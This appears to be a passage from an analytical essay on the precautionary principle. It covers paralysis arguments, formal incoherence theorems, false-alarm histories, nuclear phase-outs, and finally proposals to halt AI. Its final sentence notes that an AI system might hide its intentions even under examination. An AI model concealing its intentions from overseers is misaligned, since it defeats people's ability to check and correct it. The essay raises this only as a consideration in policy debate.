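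These unknowns cancel out for someone who only adds up good and bad effects, but not for someone who thinks causing a death is worse than allowing one. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling a pair of magic dice for a prize of one dollar, where a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. Most people who believe in a duty not to harm would refuse to roll, because a chance of saving one person doesn't make up for a chance of killing another.

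Saving people yourself has no special importance comparable to that of not killing them. Suppose you have a dose of medicine that could save one person, and somebody else could use it to save five people you can't reach. You should clearly hand it over, even though you would then be allowing a benefit instead of causing one.

Some simple arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose there will be N distant events, and each is equally likely to be a death or a saved life whatever you do. If you act, you cause them, and if you sit still, you merely allow them. Let a saved life count as 1, a death you allow as −1 and a death you cause as −k, where k is greater than 1. Sitting still has an expected value of zero. Acting has an expected value of

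B − N(k − 1)/2,

where B is the foreseeable benefit of the act, measured in lives. If causing a death is twice as bad as allowing one and there are 1,000 events, the act must save more than 500 lives to be worth doing. If causing a death is only 1 percent worse, it must still save more than five. A trip to buy milk fails either test, and so does rescuing a child, whose descendants will have distant effects of their own.

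MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that anyone who accepts the usual principles about harm should do as little as possible. They consider this absurd and treat it as a reason to doubt the principles. A precautionary principle based on them would also be self-defeating, because precautions have distant effects too. Banning a pesticide changes what farmers grow and when they travel, which affects who is born, just as using the pesticide does.

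The argument also poses a problem for Hansson's earlier view that the chance that building a bridge leads to a war cancels out the chance that not building it does. The two chances cancel out only if a war the builders cause counts the same as a war they fail to prevent.

### Ways out and the rules they need

The philosopher James Lenman suggests ignoring effects that even a conscientious person couldn't foresee. If "unforeseeable" means "below a certain probability", a fixed threshold gives bad results. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button whose chance of killing one person is just small enough to ignore. Someone about to press it learns that it might kill a million people instead, with the same probability, and should obviously reconsider. The threshold therefore has to fall as the possible harm grows. Such a threshold does not clearly exclude distant effects, because their total is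 so large.

Others deny that a driver harms the people who die in accidents centuries later, because many other people's choices come in between. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the case of an arms trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictator and shares responsibility for the killings, even though the dictator's soldiers carry them out. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* answers that we blame the trader without blaming every supply chain that made a murder possible. This seems right about blame, because the trader knows what the weapons are for, whereas the driver knows at most that some deaths will follow and others will not occur.

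The reply needs a rule that a harm counts against an act only if people can trace the harm to that act. This rule would permit shopping, but it would be awkward for defenders of precaution because it would exclude unforeseen harms such as the damage to the ozone layer.

A third reply relies on a form of hypothetical consent. For any particular person, alive now or later, the trip to the supermarket is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. Nobody's prospects get worse and the shopper's improve, so nobody has reason to object beforehand. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a town considers buying an ambulance that can't brake for a pedestrian when stopping would cost the lives of more people on board. Every resident might be safer with this ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to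 buy it.

The town would be less obviously wrong than Foot's driver, because each resident gains from the ambulance, while the walker on the path gains nothing. If the town may buy it, hypothetical consent is a promising solution. It would permit shopping but not a factory that worsens the prospects of the village beside it. But officials would also have to ask whose prospects a precaution worsens. A patient waiting for a delayed drug could object to the delay, so forgone benefits would count again.

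It is also unclear whether sitting still avoids doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until she suffocates, you have killed her by not moving. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett held that people bring about whatever depends specifically on their keeping still. If a whole future depends on someone staying at home, perhaps that person causes the deaths in it, just as a shopper would. Then k applies to both options, and the distant effects cancel out again. An absolute right against harm would instead forbid both options. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't certain that their argument favours immobility, but they think that inactivity normally counts as allowing harm rather than doing it, and that anyone who denies this has the burden of proof.

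Their preferred escape is to act for the sake of the distant future. Someone working to prevent human extinction is no longer weighing a small present benefit against enormous unknown effects, because the hoped-for benefit is also enormous. This escape requires no threshold or consent, but it permits only acts that serve the long-term future, which would leave almost no time for anything else. It also gives up most of what made imposed risk useful as a baseline, because one person may develop a technology to protect future generations while another tries to ban it for the same reason. To choose between the two, officials would have to compare the likely good and harm of each action.

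## 2006 to 2024: proofs of incoherence and versions that compare options

The strong version of the precautionary principle judges each option separately, so it can forbid all of them. A comparative version ranks the options instead. If two options are both dangerous, it recommends the one less likely to end in disaster. Nobody has to decide beforehand which dangers to ignore, so a comparative principle might not need a baseline.

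In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published two theorems against principles of this kind in an article called *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. As the philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem (2017) observes in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Peterson showed that the principle contradicts other conditions he took to be part of good decision-making, not that it contradicts itself, as his title suggests. A defender can therefore keep the principle by rejecting one of those conditions, and the dispute has mostly been about what would be lost by doing so.

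### Two prizes that change places

Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to call for precaution. Let f(X) be the chance that act X has a fatal outcome. His first theorem is about this rule:

- if f(X) < f(Y), then X is better than Y;
- if f(X) = f(Y), then X and Y are equally good.

The theorem requires only comparisons of likelihood, but numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose an act will probably win you some money but might kill you, and somebody offers to swap the two outcomes, so that you would probably die but might win the money.

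| | Death | £10 | £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original act | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| After the swap | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Peterson's other main condition, covariance, is that an act gets better when a good outcome changes places with a worse one that was more likely. But the chance of death is still 10 percent after this swap, so the precautionary rule ranks the two acts as equally good, which contradicts covariance.

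Peterson also assumed that people can rank all their options, and that an act is never worse than another if it does at least as well whatever happens. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves the theorem without either assumption. The proof swaps two catastrophes instead of two prizes. For example, a policy might have a 30 percent chance of killing ten million people and a 10 percent chance of killing one million. Swapping the two chances would clearly be better, but the rule treats both cases the same because the chance of some catastrophe is 40 percent in each.

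The easiest reply is to drop the clause on ties, which Stewart grants a defender might do. You could then pick the act with the lowest chance of death and use the prizes to break ties. This rule is coherent and gives the right answer in the example, but it is so strict that it ranks a 10 percent chance of death with a £10 prize above a 10.0001 percent chance with a £1 million prize.

### Whether a benefit can make up for a danger

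Peterson's second theorem uses a milder rule, which has no clause on ties and ignores small differences. It compares acts whose fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely. If d is the smallest difference in likelihood that matters, the rule is:

if f(Y) − f(X) ≥ d, then X is better than Y.

Peterson thought this rule so weak that no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject it. But he proved that, given his assumptions about ranking and dominance, it is inconsistent with what he calls the Archimedean condition. Under that condition, some non-negligible increase in the chance of a fatal outcome can be offset exactly by better odds among the other outcomes. Boyer-Kassem illustrates the idea with a lottery, adapted from Steel, in which you are equally likely to win 10, win 5, lose 5 or lose 10. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from the larger prize to the smaller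 one makes the lottery worse, and shifting 10 points from the larger loss to the smaller one makes up for it exactly.

Boyer-Kassem would reject the Archimedean condition. Peterson had described the intuition behind precaution as the belief that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if that means giving up an enormous benefit. Anyone who believes this already denies that benefits can offset a higher chance of disaster. Peterson (2017) defended his theorems in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, but conceded that the intuition behind the condition conflicts with the precautionary principle. Boyer-Kassem's rejoinder, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), builds on this concession. It argues that people who accept precaution and reject the trade-off contradict only a condition they never accepted. On this reading, the theorem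 shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and whether to depart is a question about values.

Boyer-Kassem is right about the logic, but the consequence is that no benefit, however large, can justify a sufficiently higher chance of disaster. Boyer-Kassem adds that it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another. This is a good reason to refuse some trades, such as a factory's profits for its neighbours' lives, but not all of them, since sometimes the people who bear the extra danger are also the ones who benefit.

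Boyer-Kassem also objected that the theorem covers too few cases. Comparing outcomes requires listing them, and precaution is partly meant for situations where nobody can, such as the early use of chlorofluorocarbons. Peterson answered that the theorem makes no assumption about what the decision-maker knows. It requires only that the outcomes could be ranked, for example by someone with more information. This reply defends the theorem but doesn't make the rule more useful to an official who can't foresee damage to the ozone layer.

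The remaining objection is to Peterson's rule itself, which, as formally stated, considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a repair team that can fix a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. Suppose the first method has a 20 percent chance of killing the team, from a single device that might explode. The second involves five such devices, each with a separate 10 percent chance of killing them, for a total of 50 percent. The rule compares 20 percent with 10 and selects the second method, which is fatal half the time. If someone describes the five explosions as one event, the rule compares 20 percent with 50 and selects the first.

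Peterson replied that established decision rules can also depend on how people describe a problem. Boyer-Kassem answered that someone then has to say which description is correct and why.

### Small steps and fixed thresholds

In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson avoids this difficulty by considering only choices in which each act has a single possible catastrophe. Any general precautionary principle should be able to handle such simple choices, so a contradiction there is already a problem. Stefánsson also weakens the condition on trade-offs. Steel had complained that nobody can say what would "precisely" offset a danger when evidence is graded only roughly, as "some evidence" or "minimal evidence". Stefánsson requires only that better odds among the other outcomes can sometimes *at least* make up for a higher chance of catastrophe.

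His example of such a trade is research on artificial intelligence. He noted in 2018 that most people supported this research despite warnings of catastrophe, because of promised benefits such as fewer road deaths and more accurate diagnoses. Their support shows that people make these trades, but not that they are right to make them.

The weaker condition still produces a contradiction if preferences are transitive, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Suppose a one-percentage-point difference in the chance of catastrophe is enough to matter, and a government can choose among four projects.

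| Project | Chance of catastrophe | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | Modest |
| B | 2.4% | Enough to make B at least as good as A |
| C | 2.8% | Enough to make C at least as good as B |
| D | 3.2% | Enough to make D at least as good as C |

No single step is large enough to trigger the rule, so the government may accept each one. By transitivity, D is at least as good as A. But D is 1.2 points more dangerous than A, so the rule ranks A above D.

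A defender could reject transitivity, which a few philosophers have argued against on other grounds. The usual objection is that intransitive preferences let other people exploit you. A government that held project D would pay to exchange it for A. It would then have no objection to moving from A to B, from B to C and from C back to D, where it would pay again to return to A. A defender could also refuse all trade-offs between catastrophe and ordinary benefits, but this has the drawback already described.

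A less drastic way out is a threshold version, which ranks acts whose chance of catastrophe is above a fixed limit below acts whose chance is not, whatever their other benefits. Stefánsson shows that this version is compatible with transitivity and with trade-offs that don't start exactly at the limit. But it violates a condition he calls sub-alternative dominance. Under this condition, if you would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season, you should prefer Boston for the whole year. The condition exempts cases in which the parts affect one another. For example, you might like a few drinks on any given evening without wanting to drink every evening, because the effects build up.

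Chemicals can violate the condition even when they don't interact. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and a regulator is considering three new chemicals. Approving one carries a 0.4 percent chance of catastrophe, and rejecting it carries 0.1 percent, because farmers will use something else. The benefits justify approving each chemical on its own. But approving all three carries a chance of about 1.2 percent, while rejecting all three carries about 0.3 percent, so the threshold version ranks three rejections above three approvals.

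Stefánsson concludes that a regulator using the threshold version could not safely assess chemicals one at a time as farmers applied for approval. The regulator would have to consider together every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval, which is impossible. Stefánsson thinks no good rule for choosing public policies would have this result, although he allows that it may not count as incoherence.

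The drawback seems smaller than that. Small risks of ruin accumulate, as Taleb and colleagues stressed, so a regulator who wants to limit the total risk has to keep track of it anyway. Unfairness is the more awkward consequence. If the regulator approves the first two chemicals, it refuses the third manufacturer's product because it came later, even though it is no more dangerous than the others. A fixed limit can thus produce new-source bias unless officials are willing to withdraw old approvals to make room for better products.

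Boyer-Kassem, in *Comment*, questions the scope of Stefánsson's results too, using the theory of how groups can consistently combine their members' judgments.

### When options can't be compared

Boyer-Kassem had left defenders another possible reply. Peterson's original theorems assume that people can always judge one of two options better or both equally good, but often they can't. It is hard to compare the value of saving an eighty-year-old with that of saving a ten-year-old, and harder still to compare either with preserving a forest. Peterson suggested that someone could extend his result to incomparable values, but Boyer-Kassem doubted it.

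Stewart made the extension by asking which options are acceptable, without assuming that anyone can rank them. Suppose a council has two defensible ways of valuing three flood defence plans. One ranks them X, Y, Z and the other Z, Y, X. On one way of modelling this choice, the acceptable plans are those that come first on at least one defensible ranking, so X and Z are acceptable and Y is not. Calling X acceptable doesn't imply that it is at least as good as Z. Stewart also allows some events to be incomparable in likelihood, which covers many cases of deep uncertainty.

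In these terms, Peterson's milder rule says that an act is unacceptable if an alternative is sufficiently less likely to end in catastrophe. The condition on trade-offs now requires only one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, where one act is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe but is still acceptable. To escape this version of the theorem, a defender has to deny that any such pair exists.

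The proof takes only a few lines, because the condition is simply that the rule has an exception. It therefore won't persuade people who think that no benefit could ever make up for a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe, since they will deny the exception for the same reason they accepted the rule. Stewart does establish that appealing to incomparable values doesn't help anyone else, because a defender who admits one exception can't keep a rule without exceptions, whether or not the values can be compared.

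Stewart then considers making precaution one step in a longer procedure. The decision-maker first keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one of the probability estimates the evidence allows. Among those options, the decision-maker picks the one whose lowest expected value across the estimates is highest. When the evidence allows only one estimate, this is the same as ordinary expected-value reasoning.

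The order of the steps can matter a lot when both options are dangerous. Suppose a food preservative may be toxic, and the evidence is consistent with any probability from 10 to 90 percent.

| Option | Value if harmless | Value if toxic | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ban | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Limited use | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On every estimate, either approval or a ban has an expected value of at least 5, so limited use never comes first and the first step removes it, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Approval and a ban then tie, and the procedure can't choose between them. Reversing the steps would save limited use. Stewart also mentions a proposal by Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches that puts avoiding catastrophe first and expected value second. It gives precaution more weight but, like the rule with the million-pound prize, lets a tiny difference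 in danger outweigh any benefit.

### Testing a precaution by its own standard

Steel accepts that his principle implies Peterson's milder rule, and he told Stefánsson that he takes the proofs to show which parts of standard decision theory he has to reject. His answer to the charge of incoherence doesn't depend on ranking every option. He treats the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy as adjustable, and calls each way of specifying them a version of the principle. He then places two requirements on any precaution that a version recommends.

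*Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution does not also count against it. *Efficiency* requires preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

One version that Steel favours recommends phasing out or significantly restricting any activity that could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Greenhouse gas emissions qualify because the mechanism is well understood and many millions of people could suffer severe harm. Steel puts the cost of a carbon tax at 1 to 3.5 percent of world economic output by 2050. He sees little basis for calling that a catastrophe, so the tax passes the consistency test. A cheaper measure that also passed and restricted emissions significantly would be preferable on grounds of efficiency.

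Steel also uses consistency to limit what the principle can justify. The precautionary principle can't justify a preventive war, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, if every version that recommends the war also counts against it. People might defend such a war as a precaution against terrible weapons, but a war can itself lead to catastrophe by a plausible mechanism.

This is enough to stop the principle from producing contradictory recommendations. If a reactor accident and the extra warming from coal could both be catastrophic, Steel's favoured version doesn't recommend that the country replace its reactors with coal plants. It may still recommend replacing them with wind and solar power, if those carry no comparable danger.

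Sometimes every available precaution fails the consistency test. Munthe points out that consistency is a requirement on precautions, so it can't show that a version of the principle is mistaken. A version that never recommends anything consistently is just useless, like a rule against torturing unicorns. When every precaution fails, the principle stays coherent but recommends nothing, unless officials switch to another version.

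### A baseline inside the conditions

Steel's freedom to switch versions is where a baseline comes back in. In the earlier notation, H(a) is the set of plausible serious harms that option *a* might cause, and B is the set of harms that count. Let B now contain every harm that is bad enough for Steel's harm condition and well enough supported for his knowledge condition. A precaution *r* passes the consistency test if

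H(r) ∩ B = ∅.

This is the same filter that defenders used to rescue the strong version from paralysis, except that Steel sets it with two adjustable thresholds.

Much depends on the settings. In an invented example, a pesticide might kill 1,000 people through a mechanism that scientists consider plausible but haven't confirmed. Banning it would let malaria kill 100 people, and that figure is well documented.

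| Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths | Plausible mechanism | Both harms count, so the ban fails the consistency test |
| At least 500 deaths | Plausible mechanism | Only the pesticide's harm counts, so the principle recommends a ban |
| At least 50 deaths | Documented harm | Only the ban's harm counts, so the pesticide stays |
| At least 500 deaths | Documented harm | Neither harm counts, so the principle requires nothing |

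None of these versions contradicts itself, but between them they support every possible answer. Munthe makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that there are innumerable ways to set the two conditions, and that these can lead to radically different precautions that all meet Steel's requirements. Munthe thinks that to choose among them, Steel needs an ethical theory of how much people should give up for precaution.

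Steel holds that scientific uncertainty must not become a reason for endless delay, which counts against requiring documented harm where documenting it would take decades. He also argues from history that regulators have acted too late more often than too early. These considerations favour the first two rows of the table over the last two, but they don't help with the choice between 50 deaths and 500. In the admiring *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (Boyer 2019), Boyer-Kassem notes that an appendix contains an important uniqueness theorem about suitable versions. He still concludes that nobody could apply Steel's principle without further discussion and value judgments.

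Comparing options can therefore replace a baseline only if officials weigh every harm by its size and likelihood. They then don't have to exclude any harm in advance, but they need the estimates that precautionary principles were meant to make unnecessary. Officials who lack those estimates can use Steel's thresholds, which are also a baseline, though a more modest one than novelty or imposed risk because they filter harms by kind and so treat coal and reactors alike.

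Neil Manson, who reviewed Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thought the conditions were too vague to settle which harms count. He asked what makes something an economic catastrophe, and how to compare it with a catastrophe for human health. Steel had given one clear example of a catastrophe and one of something that wasn't, but these don't settle the cases in between. Manson also repeated his 2007 complaint about "irreversible", since Steel doesn't say how long damage must last to count. The vagueness matters because whoever decides what counts as a catastrophe also decides which precautions pass the consistency test.

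Manson's other main objection was that Steel counts the same harm two or three times. Steel wants precaution to influence how scientists assess evidence, which kinds of rules governments adopt and which version of the precautionary principle regulators apply. Suppose that, to be safe, scientists double an uncertain estimate of the danger from a modified crop, and a regulator doubles it again for the same reason. The crop then faces a standard four times as strict as the evidence supports, which neither may have intended. This serious risk seems avoidable if scientists report their safety margins and regulators take them into account.

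Manson also defended the practice of looking for the side effects of regulation. Steel had called it biased because the people who do it look for harmful side effects and ignore beneficial ones, such as cleaner air from a climate policy. Manson replied that this is a complaint about those people, not the method. An analyst who wants a fair comparison can correct the bias by counting the beneficial side effects as well.

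Vague thresholds would be less worrying if people had to commit to them before seeing which decisions they led to. A regulator who sets the harm condition at 500 deaths in order to ban the pesticide would then have to apply the same threshold to the next vaccine or power plant, even if the result was unwelcome. Steel's principle doesn't require this, because it lets officials choose a different version for each set of circumstances.

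## 2013 to 2022: what happened when technologies were restricted

Steel's thresholds would be easier to choose if history showed which mistake regulators usually make. An official who knows that earlier regulators nearly always acted too late has a reason to ask for less evidence than they did. According to Neil Manson's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel argues that a lack of precaution did severe damage in numerous cases, while too much precaution blocked or delayed a useful technology in relatively few. Random mistakes would fall on both sides about equally, so the imbalance suggests a fault in the procedure. Steel blames exclusive reliance on cost-benefit analysis, which allows a precaution only once someone has shown that its expected benefits outweigh its expected costs.

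The record also bears on the charge of self-defeat, which would matter much less in practice if holding back were usually cheap.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The histories that the European Environment Agency published in 2001 covered only hazards that regulators missed. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases of needless precaution. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of authors.

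They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected danger, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the danger did not exist. They judged the evidence by international scientific reviews where these existed, then by national ones, and otherwise by journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
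|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | The alleged link between the measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
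| Real false alarm | 4 | Irradiated food |

The most expensive of the four was an American vaccination campaign. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu sickened twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. Officials suspended the campaign after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. The pandemic never came, and the campaign cost federal and local governments more than $120 million. The lawsuits that followed probably cost about $100 million more.

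One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Waiting would have had quasi-option value if officials could have given out the doses in time. But the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues thought people would fall ill, and perhaps die, before the stored doses reached them.

In the second case, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more maize in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to destroy much of the harvest. Neither the extra planting nor the vaccination campaign restricted a technology. In the third case, the sweetener saccharin had to carry a warning label after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think the mechanism that caused the cancer is irrelevant to humans.

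Only food irradiation resembles a halt. Irradiation kills bacteria and insects in food and makes it last longer. In 1968 American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated bacon because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no further uses until the 1980s, after a World Health Organization review had found the process safe. Nobody has fully estimated the losses from the delay. The Department of Agriculture calculated that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times its costs, and that irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner doubt that consumers lost much, since better hygiene in food factories could have prevented the same illnesses. They admit it is unclear whether public resistance led factories to improve their hygiene.

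### What counts as a false alarm

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, and that fear of them is misplaced. Their review gives good reason to distrust critics' lists of false alarms, since nearly a third of the dangers listed were real. But it doesn't show how often precaution does more harm than good, because a regulation can be a bad idea even when the risk it addresses is real.

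They correctly classify aflatoxin as a real risk, for example. But Sunstein complained that the European limits would save very few people and cost African exporters a great deal. Checking only whether the danger existed can't reveal that kind of mistake. Nitrites illustrate the same problem, although the outcome was good. They can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. Instead of banning nitrites, American officials made producers use less and add a chemical related to vitamin C, which blocks the carcinogens from forming. Within a year, these carcinogens were undetectable in nearly all bacon. This was one of Wiener's "risk-superior moves", and producers could make it only because regulators had compared the dangers of nitrites with the dangers of banning them.

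The confidence required to call a case a false alarm also keeps the count low, because scientists find it hard to show that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If eight of the 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless activities that governments had restricted, the number of false alarms would triple. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their full list so that others could do so.

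They are more persuasive about why regulators might act late. An agency that acknowledges a hazard has to address it, and may be criticized for not acting sooner. Companies sue, and rulemaking in the United States has become slower since the 1970s. Many risk assessments also come from people with a stake in the product, who tend to treat unidentified hazards as nonexistent.

These pressures are strongest when a company is already earning money from a product, as with asbestos, PCBs and leaded petrol. When a company needs permission before selling a product, the pressure can be in the opposite direction, as Huber argued. So the pattern Steel describes is better evidence of how officials regulate established products than of how they treat new ones.

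### The reactors that closed after Fukushima

Nuclear power allows a more direct test of Sunstein's claim that precautions create dangers of their own, because two countries shut down working reactors after the accident at Fukushima in March 2011. In Japan all the reactors stopped. Utilities burned fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used the price rise as a natural experiment, since it resulted from the accident rather than from changes in people's health. The researchers found that people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did.

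To judge the shutdown, the deaths from cold should be compared with the deaths from any later accidents it prevented, which nobody can observe. The death toll of the accident itself is the wrong comparison, because keeping the other reactors closed could not save the victims of an accident that had already happened. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), still includes the finding about cold weather but omits the comparison with the accident. The finding is still important because it shows that a halt can kill people by raising their heating bills. The government might have prevented some of these deaths by subsidising heating for people at risk, but deaths from the smoke of the replacement fuels would add to the total.

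Air pollution was the main harm from Germany's nuclear phase-out. Germany had seventeen reactors in 2011 and closed eight that year, a ninth in 2015 and a tenth in 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from 2010 to 2017 and data on demand, weather and fuel prices. The model predicted each power plant's hourly electricity output with and without the closures.

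The closures cut nuclear output by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38 percent. Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost output, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest. Carbon dioxide emissions were 13 percent higher than they would have been without the closures. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year, over a third of Britain's yearly asbestos deaths around 2001. A review of false alarms would not count this policy, because reactor accidents are a real danger.

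The researchers also estimated the damage using readings from pollution monitors near the plants, rather than the plants' reported emissions, and counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. This halved the estimate from $8.7 billion a year to $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths at the $7.9 million they assigned to each life. They preferred the higher figure because the emissions-based method covered more pollutants and better reflected how far pollution travels. But in the journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered their estimate of the phase-out's total social cost from about $12 billion a year to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

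### Accidents that did not happen

The phase-out also reduced the risk of an accident. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost between $330 billion and $750 billion over forty years. At the higher figure, closing ten reactors for $12 billion a year would be worthwhile if they had about a 1.6 percent chance each year of causing such an accident. If closing them cost €3 billion a year, a chance of less than half a percent would be enough.

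Such probabilities can be very uncertain. According to Hansen and Tickner, a 1975 American report put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 at anywhere from 1 in 250 to 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. For ten reactors, that is a yearly chance of 0.04 to 4 percent, a range that includes both break-even points. But Three Mile Island did far less damage than Fukushima, and accidents as bad as Fukushima should be rarer. Jarvis and colleagues found that even the highest estimates of the accident and waste costs avoided were far below $12 billion a year. They are probably right that the phase-out did more harm than good, though their lower 2022 cost estimate narrows the margin.

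Critics dispute what would have happened without the closures. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that the phase-out greatly accelerated investment in renewable energy, which lowered its price worldwide, and that the claim of higher carbon emissions therefore "does not seem valid". Jarvis and colleagues had tested part of this objection. Because Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 percent of production after deciding to close the reactors, they reran their model assuming that renewable plants would have produced 30 terawatt-hours less by 2017 without the phase-out. emLab's *Out of phase*, a later summary of the research, reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the effects lasted through 2019. This answers the objection for Germany. It does not measure any benefit to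 other countries from cheaper solar panels, which could be large but is hard to attribute to one policy.

*Nuclear phase-out* raises the more general concern that research on Germany relies mainly on simulations. No one can observe a Germany that kept its reactors, so every estimate depends on modeling one. Still, a different analysis of hourly generation data, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also found that the closures increased avoidable carbon emissions.

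But a government that wanted to close its reactors could have avoided this harm by closing coal plants first and keeping the reactors running until it had enough renewable power to replace them. The German figures measure the harm from one halt, in a country where old coal plants were available to make up the lost power.

### The cases that no record can include

Economists could estimate the German losses because they knew what the closed reactors would have produced. When a government stops a technology early, nobody has a record to base such an estimate on. Hospital statistics don't include cures that nobody looked for, for example, so it is easy to underestimate the benefits lost to an early halt.

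Successful precautions are hard to recognise too. If Britain had banned asbestos in 1900, it would have prevented many deaths, but historians would have had no victims to count. Critics might even have listed the ban as a false alarm. Case histories therefore leave out some of the best and some of the worst precautions, and there is no reason to expect these omissions to balance.

The record also gives mixed support to the view that mistaken precautions do only temporary harm. Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can quickly notice and correct over-regulation. Governments did notice within a season that swine flu had not returned, and a warning label is easy to remove. But new approvals for irradiation took more than a decade, and the German closures were still causing harm eight years later.

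The record is weak evidence about technologies that might cause human extinction, as supporters of an AI halt believe more capable AI could, because only survivors can consult it. The Earth's long survival, which Taleb and colleagues cited in favour of leaving nature alone, has the same weakness. Suppose people had introduced fifty technologies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of causing extinction. They would have had about a 60 percent chance of surviving all fifty. Any historian alive afterwards would find that none of the fifty had caused extinction, just as they would if none had carried that risk.

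We can also learn less from ordinary cases when the possible loss is human extinction. At 1,100 deaths a year, a halt like Germany's would kill 11,000 people in ten years. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, it would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1.4 in a million. If it raised the chance by the same amount, the expected loss would double. Studies of past halts can improve the estimate of 11,000, but a change of one or two in a million is far too small for them to detect, and they can't show whether a new halt would raise or lower the chance of extinction.

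## 2023 to 2026: calls to halt AI and the reply that halting is risky too

Supporters of a halt asked governments to stop AI systems that nobody had built yet, but the dispute resembled the earlier ones over reactors and drugs. They described what more capable AI might do, opponents described what stopping it might do, and each side had its own idea of what counted as no change.

### Six months without a bigger model

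The argument reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared rules ensuring that new systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

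The proposed halt was narrow. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that companies could keep existing systems on the market, and that regulators could define "more powerful" by the amount of computation used in training. The institute thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but admitted that the oversight it wanted would take longer than that to set up. A pause short enough to be harmless to the leading companies would therefore have ended before its work was finished, and its supporters would have had a reason to ask for another. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no pause followed.

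Later that year the AI researcher Matthew Barnett warned that an AI pause might never end. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground turned into a treaty ban, and Germany's nuclear phase-out grew out of a moratorium that was supposed to last three months. An AI pause would be especially hard to lift if developers first had to prove their systems were safe, because a system might hide its intentions even under close examination.

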